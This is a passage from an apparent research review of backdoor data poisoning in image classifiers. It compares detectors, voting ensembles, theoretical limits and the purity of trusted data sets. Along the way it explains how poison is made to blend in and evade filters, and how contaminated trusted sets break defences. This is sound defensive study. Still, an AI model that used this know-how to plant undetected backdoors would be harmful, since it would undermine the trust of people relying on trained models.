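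*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary objects already present in photographs as triggers. Its method searches public collections for photographs that happen to contain a second object, such as jeans, a chair or a wheel, and replaces their correct labels with the attacker's label, leaving the images unaltered. With 20% of the training data poisoned, models predicted the attacker's label on about 68% of test images containing the object, while accuracy on other images fell from 79% to 72%.

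Wenger and colleagues then ran two of the standard filters on six such datasets. Activation clustering caught 9.7% of the poison. Spectral signatures caught 65%, but retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. These images should be easier to detect than the cats in hats, since their labels are wrong. The filters may have failed because jeans look different in every photograph, so they don't shift the representation in one consistent direction as a grey pixel does.

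### How far the argument reaches

These examples rule out a detector that works on any data against any attack, but leave open one that works under a stated assumption. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove negative results for the first kind of detector and positive results for the second.

The defender in this setting has an easier job than a filter, because it only has to decide whether a dataset contains poison, without finding it. It also knows the exact distribution of clean data, which no trusted set could provide. The attacker must draw the poison from a distribution almost entirely different from the clean one. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack that reduce it to chance.

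For example, suppose clean images are drawn with equal probability from an astronomically large collection, and the attacker draws only from a secret 0.1% of it. The two distributions are 99.9% different by the theorem's measure, yet every poisoned image is also a valid clean image. The only detectable difference is that repeats should appear sooner in the poisoned data, but the collection is so large that nobody will ever see one.

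The number of possible images is finite in practice, but for images the size of those in CIFAR-10, a detector with an error rate of 10% would still need at least 10^3697 training examples. The requirement is practical only for small tables of data. For Iris, a classic set of flower measurements, the same bound is about ten examples.

The theorem is limited because it doesn't require the poison to have any effect. In the case above, the secret images share no pattern that a network could learn, so they would be useless as a backdoor. A real attacker has to add a pattern that a network can learn, and a defender can try to exploit that. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in particular settings, and ask designers to state what they assume about the data or the attack.

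The paper also shows how an attacker can exploit such an assumption. In an example with two-dimensional data, the detector projects every point onto a fixed line and tests whether the projections look normal. The attacker, who knows the line, moves and relabels half of the 150 points while keeping the distribution of the projections the same. The data passes the test, but the classifier trained on it learns a different boundary.

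We can prove a good deal about an attack if we make an explicit assumption about clean data. For constant-shift triggers, Wang and colleagues assume that clean examples become steadily rarer in every direction away from their class average. From this they derive upper and lower limits on how well the attack can work, given the poisoning rate and the size and direction of the shift. Photographs may not satisfy this condition.

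### Four assumptions and how they fail

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume. Each assumption also points to a way around the defence.

| What the defence assumes | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate representations | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | The attacker designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Neural Cleanse | The attacker uses another form, such as a hat |
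| Poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data | Incompatibility clustering | The attacker uses clean-label poison that does improve it |
| Common features are enough to classify well | Partition ensembles, described below | Accuracy falls, because rare features matter too |

Filters that use a trusted set mostly belong in the top row. For example, the trusted images give SCR a better reference point, but it still works only if the poisoned images lie further from that point than the clean ones do.

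### Looking for the strongest feature

If some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues prefer one that an attacker can't violate without ruining the attack. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

A feature φ is any rule that gives 1 for images with some property and 0 for the rest. Its support is the set of training images that have the property, so the support of the grey pixel is the 250 marked planes. To define strength, imagine training many networks on random parts of the dataset. The output g(k) is the average performance on images that have the feature, when exactly k other images with the feature were in the training data. Performance here means the margin, the network's score for the image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength is what one more such image adds:

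s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed helps a network a lot with that breed, while adding one with grass in it changes very little. For a backdoor, g(0) is low, because a network trained without the trigger classifies a marked plane as a plane. If the attack works, g is high once all the poison is in the data, so the strength must be large at some point between no poison and all of it.

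The formal assumption is more demanding. If p images are poisoned and networks are trained on a fraction α of the data, the trigger's strength at k = αp must exceed that of every other feature with p images by at least some δ. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, so a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs a trigger that works, not the best one available. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the method will always find something to remove, perhaps the rare dogs. All eight of the paper's experiments used poisoned data. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defences are tested this way, which leaves their false positive rate on clean data unknown.

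Nobody knows in advance which feature to measure, so the method estimates the strength of all of them at once. It uses datamodels, simple formulas that predict a network's margin on one image from the list of images it trained on. Each formula adds up one weight per training image, and a large weight means that including the image helps. The strength of any group of images is then roughly

(average weight of the group's images on one another) − (average weight of all other images on the group).

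Poisoned images should stand out as a group whose members help one another unusually much. The search for that group goes as follows.

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the dataset, and fit the weights to their results.
2. Pick a group size and start with a random group. Swap one image in and another out whenever this makes the group stronger, and stop when no swap helps.
3. Repeat from 1,000 random starts for each of ten sizes, from 10 images to 5,120.
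4. Score each image by how often it ends up in a final group, with appearances in small groups counting for more.
5. Remove the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrain.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images are the strongest group of size p if δ > 2pC√e·n^(1/4), where n is the size of the dataset, e is the average squared error of the datamodels and C is a constant. The guarantee covers an exact search by someone who knows p, but not the swapping procedure. The exact search is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The condition is also very hard to meet if any set of images counts as a feature. Replacing one of 750 poisoned images with a clean one then creates a rival feature of almost the same strength, so δ has to be tiny.

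The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. They tested the new method against four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. After filtering, attack success never exceeded 3.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral signatures left three of the dirty-label attacks with success rates above 70%. Incompatibility clustering did slightly better than the new method against six of the eight attacks, but left the other two with success rates of 9.9% and 26.1%. Both were clean-label attacks that put the trigger on undistorted images, where incompatibility clustering's assumption is weakest.

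In one setting, the strongest-feature assumption failed. With 5% poison, half of the dataset contained enough marked images for the networks to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, this measure separated poisoned from clean images with a score of only 60.9. Training on 30% of the dataset instead raised the score to 99.3. But Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by looking at images they knew to be poisoned. A successful attack guarantees high strength at some number k of marked training images, but a defender cannot know whether the method measures strength at that k.

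Trying another value requires training another 100,000 networks. Each takes about 40 seconds to train, and a full run takes roughly a day on 16 V100 GPUs. Because even small networks and 50,000 tiny images require this much computation, the method is more useful for studying backdoors than for cleaning a large dataset.

### Voting instead of detecting

A defender could also limit the poison's effect without trying to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k groups and trains a separate network on each. The networks vote on every test image, and a tie goes to whichever class comes first in a fixed list. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each example to its group, so adding one image affects only one group and can change at most one vote.

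Suppose 50 networks look at a photograph of a plane, and 30 vote "plane", 14 "bird" and 6 something else. An attacker who turns eight "plane" votes into "bird" votes gets a tie at 22 each, and "plane" wins because it comes before "bird" in the list. A ninth vote makes it 21 to 23, and the answer changes. The prediction is therefore certain to survive any eight additions or deletions. If the counts were the other way round, with 30 for "bird" and 14 for "plane", eight changes would produce a tie that "bird" loses, so the guarantee would cover only seven. In general it is

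⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up comes earlier in the list and 0 otherwise. (With several rivals, the smallest result counts.) Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one group and the new version enter another. Eight changes thus means eight added images or four altered ones.

This method needs no trusted set and no theory of what poison looks like, but it loses accuracy because each network learns from so few images. With 50 groups on CIFAR-10, each network trains on about 1,000 images and gets 56% of test images right, while the vote gets 70%. The networks that Tran and colleagues trained on the whole dataset got 92–93%, though with a different design. For at least half of the test images, the vote is correct and adding or deleting up to nine training images cannot change it. The 250 marked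 planes would put about five in every group, far more than the guarantee covers. Raising the number of groups to 250 doesn't help, because accuracy falls to 56% and the guarantee covers only five changes. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, so 1,200 groups give 96% accuracy and a guarantee against 448 changes for at least half of the images.

Trusting part of the data helps a lot. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every network can learn its features from all the images, without using their labels. Levine and Feizi then reach 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups, and the predictions for half of the test images withstand 392 false labels.

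On harder tasks, the method greatly reduces accuracy. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on ImageNet, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network was 52.5% accurate, but accuracy fell to 35.9% with three groups and 18.3% with sixteen. Computing time was less of a problem, since smaller networks are enough for smaller groups. Training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single network, although classifying the test images took six to eight times as long.

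In practice, the vote often protects against more poison than it is guaranteed to. With sixteen groups, the guarantee can cover at most eight changes, but when Wang and Feizi poisoned 1,281 images with a one-pixel trigger, attack success fell from 67% with one network to 0.4% with the vote. Each network trained on only about 80 of those images, too few to learn such a faint mark. A large black square was easier to learn, and with 128 poisoned images the vote reduced its success only from 95% to 84%.

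*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition ensembles come within a constant factor of that limit, provided they use the training method that needs the least data. Wang and Feizi suggest a similar rule of thumb, that the number of groups a defender can use is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a task takes 10,000 examples to learn, a dataset of 50,000 supports five groups, which can guarantee safety against at most two changes.

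The argument about hats and tennis balls also applies to voting. Suppose that only ten photographs in the dataset show a rare bird. At most ten of the 50 networks will be trained on one, so they can't win the vote on their own, just as they couldn't if the ten images were poisoned. Voting protects the ensemble by suppressing whatever is rare, whether poisoned or clean, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a network needs to classify well appear in only a few examples.

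Resisting poison and finding it may also be more alike than the method suggests. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that, in statistical terms, filtering out enough backdoored examples and training a model that resists the trigger are nearly the same problem. In one direction, a model that resists the trigger can be used to find poisoned examples. If an ensemble still classifies a plane with the trigger as a plane, the defender can run the ensemble over the training set and see that its prediction disagrees with the image's label, "bird".

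### What a trusted set can tell the defender

On this view, a trusted set provides information about the clean distribution, which for photographs has no other description. That information covers only what the set contains. Suppose that 1% of genuine cat photographs include a hat. A set of 30 trusted cat photographs has a 74% chance of including no hats, and a filter that relies on it may treat every cat in a hat as suspect. The defender needs about 300 trusted photographs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one hat, and hats are only one of many rare things that a cat photograph might show.

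A larger trusted set could reveal that hats are too common in the suspect data, say on 5% of cats instead of 1%, but only if the defender thinks to count hats. It would still not show which images of cats in hats are the attacker's. The defender could remove all of these images, including the genuine ones, or keep a random fifth of them to restore the natural rate.

Pichler and colleagues' theorem puts a firmer limit on what trusted data can do. Their bound applies even to a defender who knows the clean distribution exactly, so no number of trusted examples removes the need to assume something about the attack. The paper also shows that if defenders can narrow down the possible clean and poisoned distributions far enough that a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar data from clean examples alone, then with enough trusted data they can do almost as well as someone who knows both distributions.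 The result doesn't specify how much trusted data is enough, and thirty images per class may be far too few.

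## Do poisoned examples separate when they are made to look ordinary?

Outlier filters need poisoned examples to lie apart from clean ones, so attackers have an incentive to prevent that separation. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks on linear models that evade a range of common outlier filters. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error rate on film reviews from 12% to 29%. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirms that poison from many earlier attacks on deep networks separates from clean data, but also introduces working attacks that suppress the separation.

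A better detector might still find what those filters missed. In the broadest recent test, Yang and colleagues compared eight other methods with SCR, which measures each image against a blend of trusted ones.

### Nine detectors, thirty tests

They tested each detector against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 30 tests in all, and averaged ten runs of each test. Poison made up between 0.1% and 5% of the dataset. The rival detectors included PSBD, which measures how readily a network's predictions shift, and SAM-Beatrix, which applies Beatrix to a network trained by sharpness-aware minimisation.

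Each cell below gives the average true positive rate, then the average false positive rate. The last column shows the number of tests in which a detector caught less than 80% of the poison, which Yang and colleagues treat as a failure.

| Detector | Uses clean data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Failures in 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Yes | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 0 |
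| Confusion Training | Yes | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 7 |
| SPECTRE | No | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 11 |
| AGPD | Yes | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% | 12 |
| PSBD | Yes | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% | 12 |
| SCAn | Yes | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% | 13 |
| SAM-Beatrix | Yes | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 14 |
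| Beatrix | Yes | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% | 16 |
| FLARE | No | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% | 17 |

SCR caught at least 98% of the poison in every test, and its averages barely changed on three other network designs. Every rival failed at least once on each dataset. Clean data did not guarantee a good result. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE, which used no clean data, beat all six rivals that did. But Yang and colleagues helped SPECTRE by giving it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

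SPECTRE's published false positive rate against COMBAT, a clean-label attack, is 32.90%, which is almost certainly a misprint for 3.29%. SPECTRE's results in nearly every test fit a filter that removes exactly as many images as the attacker poisoned, and so removes one clean image for each poisoned image it misses. It missed 1,562 of COMBAT's 2,500 poisoned images, and 1,562 is 3.29% of the number of clean images. The correction lowers SPECTRE's average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 3.1% to 0.6%. Removing only as many images as were poisoned also puts SPECTRE at a slight disadvantage, because Hayase and colleagues designed it to remove one and a half times as many.

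### When poison outnumbers the class

SPECTRE's average is 20 points lower on the other two datasets than on CIFAR-10. The size of the classes is a more likely explanation than the poison blending in better.

A class in CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet has only 500 images. An attacker who poisons 1% of Tiny ImageNet and gives every poisoned image the same label adds 1,000 poisoned images to that class. SPECTRE assumes that most of the class is clean, which is false here. Against BadNets at this rate, it removed about 508 poisoned images and 492 clean ones, nearly all the clean images in the class. Removing 1,000 images at random would have removed only about 333 clean ones.

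The scoring can also make this kind of mistake look like success. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, the target class holds 2,500 poisoned images and about 500 clean ones. Removing any 2,500 of them catches at least 80% of the poison, however bad the ranking. SPECTRE caught 82% or 83% in the three tests of this kind, so none of them counts as a failure, although it threw away more than 400 of the genuine images each time. (A defender could have spotted these attacks by counting, since the target class was about six times the size of any other.)

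In 14 of the 18 tests on these two datasets, poison made up about half or more of its class. In the other four, SPECTRE caught 83% of the poison on average, close to its result on CIFAR-10. Its poor averages therefore reflect its need for a mostly clean class more than any difficulty in separating the poison.

They also support using trusted images, which can help a filter identify which of two groups is genuine. SCR caught at least 99.4% of the poison in each of those 14 tests. Trusted images were not enough by themselves, though, since Beatrix also had them and caught only 2.6% of the poison from one of the same attacks.

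### Failures that are nearly total

Confusion Training caught none of the poison from an attack called FTrojan in any of ten runs on CIFAR-100, so bad luck doesn't explain the failure. It caught all of FTrojan's poison on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. It also caught none of the poison in five other tests. But for every attack it missed completely on one dataset, it caught more than 98% of the poison on another.

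Those attacks must be detectable in principle, even by this method. Qi and colleagues warned that the separation earlier filters rely on can vary from one dataset to another, and their own method seems to have the same problem. This may be because it discards images in rounds. If the network stops responding to the trigger in an early round, the method discards the poisoned images and can't recover them in later rounds.

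FLARE caught no more than 7% of the poison in any of its 17 failures. In ten of them, it discarded 9% to 10% of the clean images on CIFAR-10, about 1% on CIFAR-100 or about 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Each share is about the size of one class in that dataset, so FLARE probably treated an ordinary class as the tight cluster that poison is supposed to form.

Hou and colleagues reported their much better results with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, far more than in this comparison. A smaller cluster should be harder to recognise, but the amount of poison can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, FLARE caught 97.8% of the poison from one attack at a 1% poisoning rate, but only 1.4% of the poison from WaNet at 5%.

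SCAn has to identify the class under attack before it removes anything. In 17 of 30 tests it identified the right class, caught at least 90% of the poison, and discarded almost no clean data. In the other 13 it failed to identify the class and caught none of the poison. Three of those failures were against TaCT, the attack on a single source class that Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to catch.

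AGPD also starts by choosing a class, the one whose gradients point in the widest range of directions. In 11 of its 12 failures, it caught less than 2% of the poisoned examples. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which introduced AGPD, reports a higher true positive rate than four other methods under most attacks, at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%.

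FLARE, SCAn and AGPD each make one decision about a whole group of images, and if that decision is wrong, the scores of individual images hardly matter. SCR makes a similar decision when it screens classes. It was correct in all 30 tests, but a mistake would be just as serious.

A score can separate poisoned from clean examples perfectly and still lead a filter to remove the wrong ones. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested several scores that compare an example with its nearest neighbours in representation space. Most worked when up to 10% of the data was poisoned. One score, LID, is normally higher for poisoned examples, but at 10% poison every poisoned example scored lower than every clean one, so a filter that removed the highest-scoring examples would have discarded only clean data.

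The results of the eight rivals are also good evidence that poisoned examples separate from clean ones. In each of the 30 tests, at least one of these earlier detectors caught 85% or more of the poison while flagging no more than 5% of the clean data. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which detector to use. Discarding everything that any of the eight flagged would remove nearly half of the clean images in CIFAR-10 if they all flagged different images.

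### Poison designed to blend in

Adap-Blend, an attack from the 2022 paper on separability, is the most relevant test because it was designed to suppress the separation. FLARE caught at most 1% of its poisoned examples on each of the three datasets, and SCAn never identified the target class. Beatrix caught 41% on CIFAR-10 and much less on the other two.

Other detectors caught most of the poison. SCR caught between 98.6% and 99.8% on the three datasets. AGPD caught at least 94% on each, though on Tiny ImageNet it also flagged a third of the clean images. Confusion Training missed the poison completely on CIFAR-10 but caught 98.6% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on Tiny ImageNet. SPECTRE, one of the filters the attack was designed to evade, caught 83% on CIFAR-10 when given the class and the number of poisoned images. Poison that evades one measure of separation may therefore be easy to detect with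 another.

The layer a filter uses may explain some of the difference. *TED++* (2025) followed clean and poisoned examples through the layers of a network and found that the poisoned ones gradually moved away from the clean ones and later rejoined them. A filter that uses only a layer where they have rejoined could miss them. Hayase and colleagues suspected a similar cause when SPECTRE missed poison that still worked.

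As further evidence that clean references help, Yang and colleagues plotted the representations of one CIFAR-10 class under BAAT, a clean-label attack. The clean and poisoned images overlapped at first, but separated after SCR subtracted each image's reference. However, the plot shows only two dimensions. SPECTRE caught 97% of the poison from this attack without any trusted images, so the two groups must have differed in ways the plot doesn't show.

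### How much the comparison can prove

Yang and colleagues designed one of the nine detectors, and people usually know best how to get good results from their own method. Another group's comparison, *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), suggests how much the details matter. It tested 12 older detectors on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class was twice the size of the others. Confusion Training caught 77% of the poison from Adap-Blend, while Yang and colleagues found that it caught none. The two groups also used different network designs, and either result could be right for its own setting.

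When Lin and colleagues made the largest class 100 times the size of the others, Confusion Training caught 9% of the poisoned examples from the same attack and none from seven of the ten attacks they tried. They explain that large classes dominate the statistics many detectors rely on, while small classes provide too few images for a reliable estimate. Class imbalance is also a concern for SCR, because it screens classes by comparing them with one another, and the three datasets in its comparison all have classes of equal size.

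Lin and colleagues also tested their own detector, RPP, which adds random noise to each image and flags those whose predictions barely change. At the same 100-to-1 imbalance, RPP caught 52% to 100% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack, and flagged 3% to 25% of the clean ones.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reran 15 published defences, including spectral signatures. On CIFAR-100, average attack success after filtering with spectral signatures was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. Attacks tend to work less well with little poison, which may explain some of the difference. Incompatibility clustering did no better, with attack success between 56% and 95%.

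In their reruns, Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they say probably understates what several of the defences can do. But a defender facing an unknown attack would have little basis for choosing better settings. Abad and colleagues also repeated one test ten times and found that attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. Yang and colleagues don't report the variation between their runs, which they describe as small.

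SCR's low false positive rates are averaged over the whole dataset, but SCR removes images only from classes it suspects. On Tiny ImageNet, 0.23% of the clean data is about 230 images. Each class has 500, so SCR probably discards nearly half of the genuine images in the class under attack. The same calculation gives roughly 40% for CIFAR-100 and 20% for CIFAR-10. Removing a backdoor may justify that loss, but it is much higher than the published averages suggest.

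Another limit is that the images are tiny and the largest dataset has 100,000 of them. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are also small, while about 20% used the full ImageNet. Results on one dataset don't always hold on another. When Abad and colleagues reran Meta-Sift on ImageNet, it cut attack success to almost nothing and kept accuracy between 66% and 80%, but on CIFAR-100 it left the network only about 12% accurate, even when the data contained no poison.

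### Attacks aimed at the filter

The most serious limit is that most of the twelve attacks were designed without any filter like SCR in mind. All of them also have a single target class, as SCR assumes. A high score against them shows that SCR can find poison made to evade other defences, or made without trying to evade any. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who has read the SCR paper separately, in an appendix. About 58% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed consider an attacker who knows the defence.

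Designing a test with poisoned examples that look ordinary is difficult because the people best placed to attack a filter are often those who built it, and they have little incentive to succeed. Some still try, as in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which introduces a new attack on its own assumption that triggers and natural features can be told apart, although its detectors assess whole models rather than individual training examples.

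Lin and colleagues tried two attacks designed with knowledge of RPP's score. On balanced data, RPP still caught 99.7% of the poison from one and 90.0% from the other. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the others, those figures fell to 46.5% and 59.7%, and RPP flagged about a quarter of the clean images. Lin and colleagues say these tests cover two strategies and don't show that RPP can withstand every informed attacker. The researchers also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the clean images used to set RPP's threshold.

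A convincing answer would need a group with no stake in any of the filters to design a separate attack against each one, with full knowledge of how it works. Each attack should use the smallest amount of poison that still creates a backdoor. Yang and colleagues never used fewer than 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but Hayase and colleagues created a working backdoor on that dataset with 31. The tests should also include datasets with classes of unequal size and attacks with several targets.

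The results should also include how many clean images each filter discards, both overall and in the class under attack. Han and colleagues found that EPIC removed more than 20 times as many images as SAGE against the same type of attack. If some filter still caught nearly all the poison under these conditions, without discarding much of the clean data in the attacked class, defenders could reasonably rely on separability. If each filter failed against the attack designed for it, defenders could rely on separability only against attackers who don't know which filter is in use.

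## How pure must the trusted set be, and can anyone certify it?

In the comparison of nine detectors, SCR had 30 trusted images per class. All of them were clean, because Yang and colleagues had made the poison themselves and knew where it was. A defender with real data has no such record, so whoever chooses the trusted images may let some poison through.

### Five defences with contaminated sets

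Zeng and colleagues measured how much a few bad examples in the trusted set harm five defences. They ran each defence with a clean set, then again with the bad examples mixed in.

Only one of the five, a frequency detector, looks for poisoned images, by searching an image's frequency spectrum for traces of a trigger. MNTD tests whether a trained network contains a backdoor, while Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are designed to remove a backdoor from a network. MW-Net trains on data with many wrong labels and uses the trusted set to weight each training example.

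| Defence | Measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean trusted set | Contaminated set | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 in 100 |
| MNTD | Score for recognising backdoored networks | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 in 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 in 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 in 1,000 |
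| MW-Net | Accuracy on clean test images | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 in 100 |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic decline with less than 1% poison, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim for all five defences. The claim is strictly true only of I-BAU, which was tested at 0.8%. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, while Neural Cleanse was tested at 3% and MW-Net at 20%. The table gives only one contaminated set for each defence, so these figures aren't thresholds, and Neural Cleanse might already do badly at 1%.

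I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both stamp a trigger on some of the trusted images and retrain the network to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that I-BAU is more fragile because it stamps fewer images, so poisoned images in the trusted set more easily counteract the retraining.

MW-Net kept more than half of its improvement over ordinary training even when 20% of the labels in its trusted set were wrong. The training data had the same share of wrong labels, so a defender could get a trusted set about that accurate by picking training images at random.

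The frequency detector's collapse may not be typical. In the Meta-Sift comparison, 100 images drawn at random from data with 5% poison should have included about five poisoned ones, yet the detector caught 44.9% of the poison. The two experiments differed, but the damage evidently depends on more than the number of poisoned images.

None of the five filters data by searching for outliers among a network's representations. The results show that contamination can ruin a defence, but not how much contamination SCR or Beatrix could withstand.

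### Representation filters tolerate more, where anyone has checked

Two representation filters have been tested with poisoned images in their trusted sets, and both tolerated some contamination. Tang and colleagues contaminated between 1% and 25% of SCAn's trusted images in each class, and SCAn still identified the attacked class when up to 17% were contaminated. Ma and colleagues found that Beatrix remained effective with up to five poisoned images per class, about 16% of its trusted images. A rival method that detects unfamiliar inputs was much less robust in the same test.

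Beatrix's tolerance of contamination makes sense because the method describes each class by medians, which five contaminated images out of 30 can't move far. SCAn uses its trusted images to estimate how much clean images vary. Contamination below 17% should increase that estimate, but apparently not enough to matter.

If these results hold generally, a defender may not need to certify anything when poison is rare. In the "bird" class, the 250 marked planes make up 5% of the total, so a random draw of 30 images would include one or two planes on average, and more than five less than 1% of the time. But if two thirds of a class is poisoned, as in several of the Tiny ImageNet tests, a random draw of 30 contains about 20 poisoned images. Those are also the cases in which a filter most needs trusted images to identify the genuine group.

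Both tests measured whether the filter could identify the attacked class. Picking out individual poisoned images is harder, and contamination might spoil that sooner.

Yang and colleagues report no test with poisoned references in the main text of the SCR paper. They varied the number of references, and they describe the appendices as covering other matters, such as thresholds, higher poisoning rates and an attack designed for SCR.

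SCR may be vulnerable to poisoned references. Its threshold is the mean of the trusted scores plus 2.5 standard deviations, so poisoned references can inflate the standard deviation and raise the threshold, as the poisoned numbers did in the three-deviation example. If five of the 30 references carry the trigger and get similar scores, the same masking limit keeps those scores within 2.2 standard deviations of the mean. A suspect image with the same score would therefore always pass.

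A single poisoned reference might also hide evidence of poisoning in a suspect image. If one trusted "bird" is a marked plane, the blend of references that SCR subtracts from the suspect image can include the mark, and subtracting it removes the evidence. SCR's penalty on relying too heavily on one reference would limit this, but only an experiment could show by how much.

### Larger sets are harder to keep clean

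Researchers assume very different amounts of trusted data. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* requires at least one clean image per class, while the five defences that Zeng and colleagues tested use 100 or 1,000 in total. According to Han and colleagues, the De-Pois defence assumes that someone has verified 20% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 10,000 images. Its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks to 0.5%.

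With 250 clean images instead of 2,000, Confusion Training still caught at least 84% of the poison in each of the 11 attacks that Qi and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. But it discarded as much as 21% of the clean data, and 12.5% when there was no poison. The retrained networks were still more than 91% accurate, so a defender with plenty of data might accept this loss.

A larger trusted set gives the filter more information about clean data, but each added image could be poisoned. If 1% of the images an inspector approves are poisoned, a set of 20 has an 82% chance of being entirely clean, a set of 300 has a 5% chance, and a set of 1,000 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

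### What 48 inspectors missed

To test how well people spot poisoned images, Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 versions of a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoning 10% of the images in each version with a different attack. A different group of three inspectors checked each version. The inspectors looked at each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and the label correct.

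The last column below, calculated from their results, shows the share of poisoned images among those an average inspector would approve.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Poisoned images missed | Poison left in the approved set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Images and labels | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Images only | 5 | over 86% | at least 9.5% |

The inspectors flagged less than 14% of the image-only poison and 9.13% of the clean images, so their approval was very weak evidence that an image was free of this kind of poison.

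They did well when a label was wrong, but perhaps not well enough. An approved set of 1,000 would contain 10 to 13 poisoned images, more than the eight that severely weakened I-BAU. However, SCAn and Beatrix could probably identify the attacked class even with the set in the last row.

More inspectors would help with visible poison. Suppose three people check every image and one objection is enough to reject it. If their mistakes are independent, the poison left by attacks on both images and labels falls from 1.3% to about 0.02%, but a quarter of the clean images are rejected too. For image-only attacks, the poison left falls only from 9.5% to 8.6%. Zeng and colleagues report averages, so we can't tell how often their inspectors made the same mistakes.

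The inspectors had to find faint distortions in CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels across. Such distortions may be easier to see in larger photographs, but Zeng and colleagues leave that question open. Three of the five image-only attacks were versions of Narcissus, so the 86% figure depends heavily on one family of attacks.

### Automated selection against a random draw

Software could choose the trusted set instead, for instance by using a filter in reverse. Zeng and colleagues tried five outlier scores in this way on CIFAR-10, each against 12 attacks. In 25 of the 60 cases, the chosen images contained more poison than a random draw would have, and in only one case were they completely clean. (One published figure, about seven times as much poison as chance on data that was already 20% poisoned, is impossible, since no set can be more than 100% poisoned.)

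The spectral score of Tran and colleagues did worse than chance in three of its 12 tests. Over all the datasets, which included road signs, faces and parts of ImageNet, it did worse than chance in 16 of 59 tests and chose a completely clean set in two. It did worse than chance against one of 11 attacks on road signs and six of nine on one ImageNet subset.

A score that helps remove the worst images can still be useless for choosing a trusted set, because a poisoned image that doesn't stand out in the direction the score measures may look typical. Meta-Sift, which needs poison to be a minority of each class, chose clean sets in all 59 tests.

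### Getting the images from somewhere safer

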